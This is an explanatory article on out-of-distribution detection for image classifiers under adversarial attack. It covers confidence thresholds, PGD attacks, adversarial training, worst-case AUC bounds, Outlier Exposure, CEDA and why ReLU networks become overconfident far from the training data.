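# Training classifiers for low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs under attack: ACET, RATIO and the evidence for them

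## How confidence is used to detect unfamiliar inputs, and how that detection is attacked

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture fits none of them. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits still returns a digit when given a photograph of a horse, sometimes with confidence near 100%. Inputs of the kind the classifier was trained on are called in-distribution, and inputs that belong to none of its classes are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers. OOD detection means identifying outliers so that a system can hand them to a person or fall back on a safe default.

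A common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to reject any input for which the classifier's confidence is low. An attacker can defeat this check by altering an unfamiliar input very slightly until the confidence rises. Since 2018, researchers have developed training methods that aim to keep confidence low even on these altered inputs. The two main ones are ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training) and RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution).

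### Confidence and the rejection threshold

A classifier with $K$ classes maps an image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, to $K$ real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x), \qquad \text{where} \quad p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}.$$

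With $K$ classes, confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, its value when the prediction is uniform (every class gets the same probability). For ten classes, the minimum is 10%.

The exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and raising the first logit from 2 to 6 raises its probability to 0.99. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave this as the reason networks seldom return a uniform prediction on an outlier. Their small digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise.

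Confidence is close to useless when taken at face value, but it works much better for ranking inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a familiar digit received higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time. For a classifier of everyday photographs, whose mean confidence on outliers was 74%, familiar images ranked higher 96% of the time. So they proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline detector. In the notation of *Igeood* (2022), the detector flags an input as an outlier if $\mathrm{Conf}(x) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is a threshold. The threshold has to be based on the network's confidences on familiar data, since 0.9 may be high for one network and ordinary for another.

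Detectors can also use scores other than confidence. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), the largest raw logit detected unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence did on ImageNet and Places365, two large datasets where many classes overlap and split the probability among themselves. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) uses confidence because it is easy to interpret and, on the evidence the paper cites, performs no worse than the alternatives. ACET and RATIO also use confidence, which they train the classifier to keep low on outliers.

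### The datasets

Five image collections recur in the experiments as training data:

- **MNIST:** greyscale handwritten digits in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **SVHN:** colour photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels, with the ten digits as classes and 26,032 test images.
- **CIFAR-10:** 32-by-32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
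- **CIFAR-100:** photographs of the same size and number, but in 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.
- **Restricted ImageNet:** larger photographs (224 by 224 pixels in the experiments here) in nine broad animal groups, each of which pools several of ImageNet's original classes.

Each collection can also supply outliers for a classifier trained on another. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), distinguishes near from far outliers by how closely the unseen class resembles a known one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near outliers because some of the classes are similar, such as CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and CIFAR-10's trucks. House numbers and random noise are far outliers. A method can do very well on far outliers but only moderately well on near ones, so an average over both kinds can mislead.

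### Two attacks

The better-known attack starts from a familiar image of class $y$. The attacker searches for a nearly identical image $z$, called an adversarial example, that the classifier assigns to another class, so that $\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y$. The attack succeeds if the label is wrong, whether the classifier's confidence in it is high or low.

The attack that matters most for ACET and RATIO starts from an outlier. Because an outlier has no correct label, the attacker searches near it for the point where $\mathrm{Conf}(z)$ is highest, instead of trying to cause a misclassification. If that confidence exceeds the threshold, the system treats the outlier as familiar. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show the effect on a photograph of a chimpanzee, an animal that CIFAR-10 does not contain. One of their networks,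 trained to have low confidence on outliers, handled the original photograph correctly but became overconfident after a barely visible change of at most 0.01 per pixel value.

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) systematically studied a version of this second attack in which the attacker also chooses the class the outlier is assigned to. For CIFAR-10 models, they report a mean confidence of 0.99 on familiar images, 0.53 on unaltered outliers and 1.00 on attacked outliers. Detectors that caught close to 85% of unaltered outliers missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones. Networks hardened against the first attack were also vulnerable, and the attacker reached the chosen class up to four times as often from an outlier as from a familiar image. They also attacked a commercial content-moderation service and fooled traffic-sign classifiers with physical objects, so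 the threat extends beyond benchmark images.

Karunanayake and colleagues also describe an attack that alters a familiar image until the detector rejects it. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave this case out. They argue that a detector should still accept a familiar image with camera-like noise, but that other small alterations make an image so atypical that rejecting it is arguably right. An imperceptible change to an outlier can never turn it into a member of a known class, so the detector should still reject it.

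### Perturbation balls and projected gradient descent

"Nearly identical" needs a definition. The usual one is a perturbation ball, the set of all valid images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$B_p(x, \epsilon) = \{\, z \in [0,1]^d : \|z - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, while the $\ell_2$ norm measures Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 lets an attacker shift all of them at once, each by up to about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 lets the attacker shift every value by about 0.018, or change one value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched. Scores measured under different norms or radii are therefore not comparable.

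To search the ball, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). The method assumes full access to the network, because it needs the gradient, the direction in pixel space along which a chosen quantity rises fastest. The attacker on an outlier $x$ chooses log-confidence. Starting from $x$ itself or from a random point in the ball, one $\ell_\infty$ step is

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big( z^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_z \log \mathrm{Conf}(z^{(t)}) \big) \Big),$$

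where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. (The name says descent, although the attacker climbs.) For the $\ell_\infty$ ball the projection just clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.50, 0.20), with $\epsilon = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.02$ and gradient (1.7, −0.4). The sign of the gradient is (1, −1), so the first step gives (0.52, 0.18). If the signs stay the same, the second step gives (0.54, 0.16), which is outside the ball, so the projection returns (0.53, 0.17). In the $\ell_2$ version, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. The first step then changes the pixels by about 0.019 and −0.005, so most of the change goes to the pixel with the larger effect.

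After a fixed number of steps, and often several restarts from random points, the attacker keeps the most confident point found. The ball may still contain a much more confident one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. They combined two versions of it with two other attacks into a test suite called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers designed to resist the first attack. All but one proved weaker than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

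### Adversarial training

The standard defence against label-flipping is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as a min-max problem. For network weights $\theta$, a loss $L$ that is large when the prediction is wrong, and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations $\delta$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

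The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. In practice, each training step draws a batch of labelled images, runs a few PGD steps on each to raise its loss, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times as much computation.

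Neither half of the problem can be solved exactly for a deep network, and the scheme depends on PGD nearly solving the inner half. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme values, which suggests that a much better attack using only gradients would be hard to find. These tests used familiar images, however. Around unfamiliar inputs, a network's output can become so flat that its gradients vanish, and PGD then stalls even if high-confidence points exist nearby (gradient masking).

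Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy an attacker can force by moving every test image anywhere within its ball. Experimenters can only report what their attack achieved, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which introduced RATIO, gives typical figures for CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. A plainly trained network had 96.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 70.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 90.8%.

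It helped much less on outliers, where the mean confidence fell only from 62.0% to 55.8% even without an attacker. The min-max problem above does not include outliers, so lowering confidence on them requires a separate term in the training objective, such as a penalty for deviating from the uniform prediction.

### Measuring detection

The most common score for a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier. Suppose four familiar images have confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four outliers have 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. Only one of the 16 pairs is in the wrong order (0.60 against 0.70), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A tie conventionally counts as half a pair, so a network with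 the same uniform output for every input also scores 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also define a conservative AUC in which ties add nothing to the score.

The AUC is computed without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one, so many papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95). If familiar inputs are the positive class, this is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) instead treats outliers as the positive class, so its figure is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Swapping the classes leaves the AUC unchanged but changes this rate, so two papers can report different quantities as "FPR95".

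Both measures depend only on how the confidences rank, and a network can rank inputs well and still give unfamiliar ones far too much confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a plain MNIST classifier on handwritten letters, its AUC was 88.0%, but its average confidence on the letters was 91.5%. The mean maximal confidence (MMC), the average of $\mathrm{Conf}(x)$ over a dataset, shows this overconfidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), the paper that introduced ACET, reports both MMC and AUC. For a plain CIFAR-10 network, the MMC was 0.949 on familiar test images and 0.825 on smoothed noise. When PGD could change each noise value by up to 0.3, the MMC on the noise rose to 1.000 and the AUC fell from 0.827 to 0.035.

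That last figure is an AUC under attack, and such figures need the most care. The quantity of interest is the worst-case AUC, in which the most confident point in each outlier's ball takes the outlier's place while the familiar inputs stay as they are:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{worst}} = \Pr\Big[ \mathrm{Conf}(x) > \max_{z' \in B(z,\epsilon)} \mathrm{Conf}(z') \Big],$$

with $x$ a random familiar input and $z$ a random outlier. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a realistic network, but it is possible to trap the result between two bounds. An actual attack finds some confident point, perhaps not the most confident, so the AUC measured after it can only be too high. This is the adversarial AUC, an upper bound. A mathematical proof may instead supply a ceiling that no point in the ball can exceed, and putting those ceilings in place of the outliers' confidences yields the guaranteed AUC,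 a lower bound.

In the example above, suppose an attack raises the confidence on the four outliers to 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. The familiar image at 0.99 still scores higher than all four, the one at 0.95 scores higher than only the last, and the other two score higher than none, so 5 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. If a proof shows that the outliers can never exceed 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.94, then 4 pairs are certain to stay in the right order under any attack.

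| | Outlier confidences | Pairs in the right order | Resulting AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 (clean) |
| After an attack | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 | 5 of 16 | 0.31 (adversarial) |
| Proved ceilings | 0.98, 1.00, 0.97, 0.94 | 4 of 16 | 0.25 (guaranteed) |

The true worst-case AUC in this example lies between 0.25 and 0.31. For real models, the gap between the bounds varies a good deal. Meinke and colleagues evaluated two CIFAR-10 models with provable guarantees, using images of house numbers as outliers. The bounds were 53.3% and 54.1% for one model, which pins down its worst-case AUC to within one percentage point, and 43.4% and 76.8% for the other.

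Papers label these numbers inconsistently. Augustin and colleagues label theirs "worst case AUC" but state in the text that they are empirical upper bounds, so they are adversarial AUCs. *ATOM* (2020), which describes a later training method, lists results under attack in columns headed simply "AUROC" and "FPR". Bitterwolf and colleagues name the adversarial and guaranteed AUC separately, but they give a network without any proof a guaranteed AUC of 0, which does not mean that an attack succeeded. In their CIFAR-10 results, ACET has a guaranteed AUC of 0 and an adversarial AUC of 88.0% on house numbers, so its true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between the two.

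## 2015 to 2018: penalising confidence on outliers

The work on training classifiers for low confidence began with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), presented at a conference in 2015. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for and found images that mean nothing to a person but that an ordinary network labels with near certainty, which they called fooling images.

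### Fooling images

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, it stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets higher confidence for some class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. The search uses only the network's outputs and can move any distance from its starting point, whereas an attack in a perturbation ball has to stay close to a given image.

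Within 50 generations, the algorithm had evolved an unrecognisable image for every digit that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool with images that evolved pixel by pixel and looked like television static. Its median confidence in these images was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. When the algorithm instead evolved a small formula that draws the image, which tends to produce stripes and repeated shapes, the median reached 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs. Following the gradient of a class probability from a nearly blank image also produced fooling images with 99.99% confidence.

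Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this happens because classifiers learn boundaries between classes. In a space of many dimensions, the region on the "starfish" side of every boundary can be far larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it is unrecognisable.

They also tried adding a class for fooling images, retraining the network and running the search again. This failed on digits, where evolution still found new fooling images at 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds, even though such images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network seems to have learned to recognise a drawing style, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of formula into the fooling class. So training on outliers can work, but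 the protection may extend only to outliers that resemble the training ones.

### Outliers from a generator

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, dropped the extra class. They kept the $K$ original classes and penalised the network for any departure from the uniform prediction on outliers. Their penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

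$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(z)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k(z)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the prediction on the outlier $z$ is uniform, and it grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches zero.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the choice of training outliers. With CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, a house-number classifier learned to reject almost everything unfamiliar. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it rejected 100% of scene photographs from a dataset called LSUN, against 46.3% for plain training, even though its training had included no LSUN images. House numbers worked badly as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they are too narrow a sample of everything that is not a CIFAR-10 object. That classifier rejected 99.8% of house numbers, but its rejection rate on LSUN fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

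Nobody can sample every kind of outlier, so Lee and colleagues looked for the most useful ones. In a two-dimensional toy problem, training with 100 outliers scattered over a large square left the classifier overconfident around the familiar data, while training with 100 from a smaller square around the data confined high confidence to the labelled region. This result suggested training on outliers just outside the familiar data, in the hope that low confidence there would spread outward.

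To make such outliers they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ produces images and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They trained both together with the classifier, whose weights are $\theta$:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \| p(z))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(z))\big].$$

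The generator can lower the KL term by producing images on which the classifier's predictions are already near uniform, and the last term by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Doing both moves its output toward the edge of the in-distribution data. Each training round updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, which learns to predict uniformly on the newly generated images.

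With the generated outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 39.1% of LSUN images, compared with 14.0% after plain training and 10.5% when house numbers served as the training outliers. The classifier trained to recognise house numbers rejected 98.9%. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 gain started from a low base, because the plainly trained network had an AUC of only 40.7% on LSUN, worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues also tuned the penalty weight and other settings on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, so their results depend on some advance knowledge of the outliers.

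### Outliers from the web

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Outlier Exposure, which used the same kind of penalty but with downloaded outliers. They expected a large and varied collection of real images to teach a network cues that would also apply to outliers it had never seen. For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned a trained classifier for 10 epochs (passes through the labelled data) with a penalty weight of 0.5. The test outliers came from other datasets, and they used the same settings for all of them.

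The gains were large on average but uneven:

| Classifier | Test outliers | AUC, plain | AUC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of eight sets | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
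| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean of eight sets | 73.1% | 87.9% |

The CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved on CIFAR-10 images, which are near outliers for it. The mean over all test sets doesn't show this because most of them contain far outliers.

The penalty worked better when the network trained on outliers from the start than when it was added by fine-tuning. For CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut the FPR95 (here the share of familiar images wrongly flagged) from 34.9% to 9.5%, while training with outliers from the start cut it to about 6%. The network trained this way also made fewer classification errors than one trained without the penalty (4.26% against 5.16%). Hendrycks and colleagues still chose fine-tuning because full training takes more time and memory.

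They compared their outliers with generated ones, running the GAN method with its published default settings and without tuning it to the test sets. On CIFAR-10 the mean AUC was 88.1% for the plain network, 89.6% with the GAN and 97.2% after they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%. Much of the GAN's original advantage may therefore have depended on tuning.

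The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of the web images barely hurt detection, while a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline when its training outliers came from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Adding noise to the training images did not produce useful outliers either, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Using web photographs as outliers made a house-number classifier better at rejecting emojis. It seems that training outliers need not resemble the test outliers, as long as they are varied enough that no single shortcut separates them from the familiar data.

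### One objective, two penalties

These methods share one training objective, the usual cross-entropy on labelled data plus a weighted loss on outliers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{out}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big].$$

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that neighbouring fields developed much the same idea under other names, such as background modelling. The versions differ in where the outliers come from and the choice of $L_{\text{out}}$.

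Outlier Exposure uses the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

$$L_{\text{uni}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z) = \log K + \mathrm{KL}(U \| p(z)).$$

It equals the penalty of Lee and colleagues plus the constant $\log K$, so the two have the same gradients. Their penalty is a KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction, so it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The sum therefore has a minimum of $\log K$, which only the uniform prediction reaches.

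The other penalty comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, where Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed a method called CEDA (Confidence Enhancing Data Augmentation) at about the same time as Outlier Exposure. CEDA trains on noise images instead of photographs and penalises the logarithm of the confidence itself:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(z) = \max_k \log p_k(z) = \log \mathrm{Conf}(z).$$

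Confidence reaches its minimum of $1/K$ only at the uniform prediction, which is therefore again the only minimiser, now with the value $-\log K$.

The two penalties agree on the goal but pull toward it with different force. Take a network with $K = 10$ classes whose logits on some outlier are $(4, 0, \dots, 0)$. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the top probability is $54.6 / 63.6 \approx 0.86$ and each of the other nine is about 0.016. The derivative of $L_{\text{uni}}$ with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/10$. For $L_{\text{conf}}$ it is $1 - p_k$ on the top logit and $-p_k$ on the others. Subtracting the gradient once from the logits (real training changes the weights, which move the logits indirectly) gives the following:

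| | Cross-entropy to uniform | Log-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.75 | −0.15 |
| Smallest possible loss | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Gradient on the top logit | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Gradient on each other logit | −0.08 | −0.016 |
| Top probability after one step | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Both steps lower the top logit and raise the rest. But the log-confidence gradient shrinks as the network's confidence rises. If the top logit were 10 instead of 4, the gradient on it would be 0.0004 for log-confidence and 0.90 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy to uniform therefore corrects a very overconfident prediction much faster.

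### What the penalised classifier learns

Real outlier collections overlap with the in-distribution data. A large sample of web pictures will contain dogs and trucks, and Lee and colleagues' generator, when trained on digits, still produced some images that looked like new digits. Where the two overlap, the first term of the objective pushes the classifier towards a confident prediction and the second pushes it towards a uniform one.

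The best compromise has a simple formula. Write $p(x|\text{in})$ and $p(x|\text{out})$ for the densities of familiar images and training outliers at $x$, and let

$$p(\text{in}|x) = \frac{p(x|\text{in})}{p(x|\text{in}) + \lambda\, p(x|\text{out})}.$$

This is the probability that $x$ is familiar if outliers turn up $\lambda$ times as often as familiar images. Suppose the network is flexible enough to choose its prediction $q_1, \dots, q_K$ at each $x$ separately. Up to a factor that does not depend on $q$, the expected loss at $x$ with the cross-entropy penalty is

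$$-\,p(\text{in}|x) \sum_{k} p(k|x,\text{in}) \log q_k \;-\; \big(1 - p(\text{in}|x)\big) \sum_{k} \frac{1}{K} \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k s_k \log q_k,$$

where $s_k$ collects the two weights on $\log q_k$. The $s_k$ add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an ordinary cross-entropy between two distributions, and $q = s$ minimises it. The optimal prediction is therefore

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,\text{in})\, p(\text{in}|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in}|x)\big).$$

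In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers. The prediction is a weighted average of the uniform distribution and what an ideal classifier would predict for a familiar image.

Suppose an image clearly shows a dog, so that an ideal ten-class classifier would be 100% confident. If no training outliers resemble it, then $p(\text{in}|x) = 1$ and the confidence stays at 100%. If training outliers are as dense around it as familiar images and $\lambda = 1$, then $p(\text{in}|x) = 0.5$ and the confidence drops to $0.5 + 0.05 = 55\%$. Overlap with outliers therefore lowers confidence on familiar images, and a heavier penalty lowers it more, to 40% with $\lambda = 2$ compared with 70% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

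Overlap need not reduce accuracy. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, build a classifier directly on this formula and note that mixing in the uniform distribution leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The dog remains the top class at 55%. The argument holds only for an ideal classifier, because a real network has limited capacity and data, but it is consistent with the small changes in accuracy that the experiments found.

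The formula does not hold for the log-confidence penalty. For an image whose class is unambiguous, the optimal prediction under this penalty has full confidence when $p(\text{in}|x)$ is above one half and is uniform when it is below. This matters little for CEDA as originally used, with random noise as the outliers, because such noise almost never looks like a photograph.

The formula also shows what a detector that thresholds confidence is measuring. Taking the largest class probability gives

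$$\mathrm{Conf}(x) = \frac{1}{K} + p(\text{in}|x) \Big[ \max_y p(y|x,\text{in}) - \frac{1}{K} \Big].$$

So confidence combines the probability that the image is familiar with the certainty about its class if it is. If the test outliers came from the same source as the training outliers, the probability of familiarity alone would be the best possible score for detecting them, and including class certainty would only add error.

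Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case where detecting outliers by their low confidence fails completely. A classifier has to identify which country issued a one-euro coin, but one side of the coin is the same in every country, and half of the training photographs show that side. The training outliers are poker chips. The correct prediction for the common side is uniform because the photograph contains no information about the country, and the penalty makes the prediction uniform on poker chips too. The confidence is $1/K$ in both cases, so the detector cannot separate these coins from chips, although a network trained only to distinguish coins from chips would do so easily.

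With unfamiliar test outliers, however, the class information can help. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several kinds of detector in the same way, using OpenImages, a large public photo collection, as the training outliers. They measured the FPR95, here the share of test outliers accepted. For CIFAR-10, the average over seven test sets was 53.0% for a plain classifier and 15.2% for Outlier Exposure. A classifier with an extra outlier class scored 18.8% when the detector used only the probability of that class, and 16.5% when it used the largest probability among the ten real classes. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100 images, where Outlier Exposure accepted 54.1%, the detector using only the extra class 72.0%, and the one using the real classes 55.2%. The plain classifier, which had no outlier training, accepted 60.4%, fewer than the detector using only the extra class.

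This helps explain an earlier disagreement. Lee and colleagues had found that an extra class overfits to the training outliers. When they used house numbers as outliers, their CIFAR-10 network rejected 0% of the unfamiliar scenes and objects. But they scored images by the extra class alone. When Bitterwolf and colleagues combined it with the class probabilities and used broad training outliers, most of the difference from the uniform penalty disappeared. Their outlier-trained detectors that used outlier information in the score all accepted 18% to 20% of outliers, averaged over five combinations of datasets. The uniform penalty is one of several ways to estimate roughly the same thing. None of them solved the problem of near outliers, since every CIFAR-100 classifier trained on outliers accepted more CIFAR-10 images than the plain one did.

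### Why ReLU networks are confident far from the data

These results all concern sampled outliers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf asked what happens far from any data. For most modern networks, the answer does not depend on how they were trained.

Each unit in a ReLU network computes $\max(0, t)$, where $t$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off, and outputs 0, or on, and outputs $t$. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is an affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides (polytopes), each with its own matrix $V$ and offset $a$. The same holds for convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units, including those that use average or max pooling.

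The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, which would mean that two logits differ only by a constant there. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(tx) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad t \to \infty.$$

In other words, scaling up almost any input eventually makes the network as confident as one likes. The proof has three steps:

1. The points $tx$ for growing $t$ form a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in a single one.
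2. In that last region the logits are $f_l(tx) = t\,\langle v_l, x \rangle + a_l$, where $v_l$ is row $l$ of $V$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_l, x \rangle$. Because the rows differ, ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" input.
3. The gap between logit $k$ and any other logit $l$ is $t\,\langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle + a_k - a_l$, which grows in proportion to $t$. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of class $k$ tends to 1.

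Suppose a three-class network has logits $0.5t$, $0.2t$ and $0$ along some ray. Its confidence at $t = 1$ is 43%, close to uniform. Merely scaling up the input raises the confidence to 95% at $t = 10$, 99.7% at $t = 20$ and 99.99% at $t = 30$.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 10$, the network in the example reaches 99.7% confidence at $t = 200$ instead of $t = 20$, because any fixed $T$ slows the growth of the gaps between logits but doesn't stop it. The theorem also covers networks trained with an outlier penalty, whatever the value of $\lambda$, since they are piecewise affine too.

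Other architectures behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances to the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}.$$

Far from all training points every exponential is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the prediction is nearly uniform. The paper makes "far" precise. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point and $A$ the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{jl} - w_{kl}|$ over pairs of classes. No two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and from this it follows that every class probability is within $\eta$ of $1/K$ whenever

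$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left( \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\eta)} \right).$$

For $K = 10$, $A = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, a distance of 2.2 is enough to keep all ten probabilities between 9% and 11%. A classifier can therefore be unsure far from its data if it is an RBF network. Meinke and Hein later obtained a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by combining them with density estimates.

The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The ray soon leaves this range, so the guaranteed high confidence may occur only at points that are not images. In the paper's experiments, uniform noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of 8.1 before a plain CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and by 28.1 for a house-number network. At those scales, most pixels are far brighter than white. But even when the scaled noise was clipped back to the valid range,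 both networks were still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

That was measured on particular networks, and no theorem implies that a ReLU network must be overconfident within the valid range. Training could in principle lower its confidence on every outlier image, but a penalty applies only to the outliers in the training sample, and an image with 3,072 pixel values has far too many neighbours to sample. CEDA reduced confidence on the noise images to the minimum, yet on every dataset except MNIST an attacker could still find points near them with confidence close to 100%.

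## 2018 to 2019: ACET, low confidence in a neighbourhood of each outlier

CEDA fails under attack because the network's output can rise steeply between the sampled noise images. Training on more noise images is unlikely to prevent this. As *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* notes, research on adversarial examples had already found that adding training images does not make a network robust.

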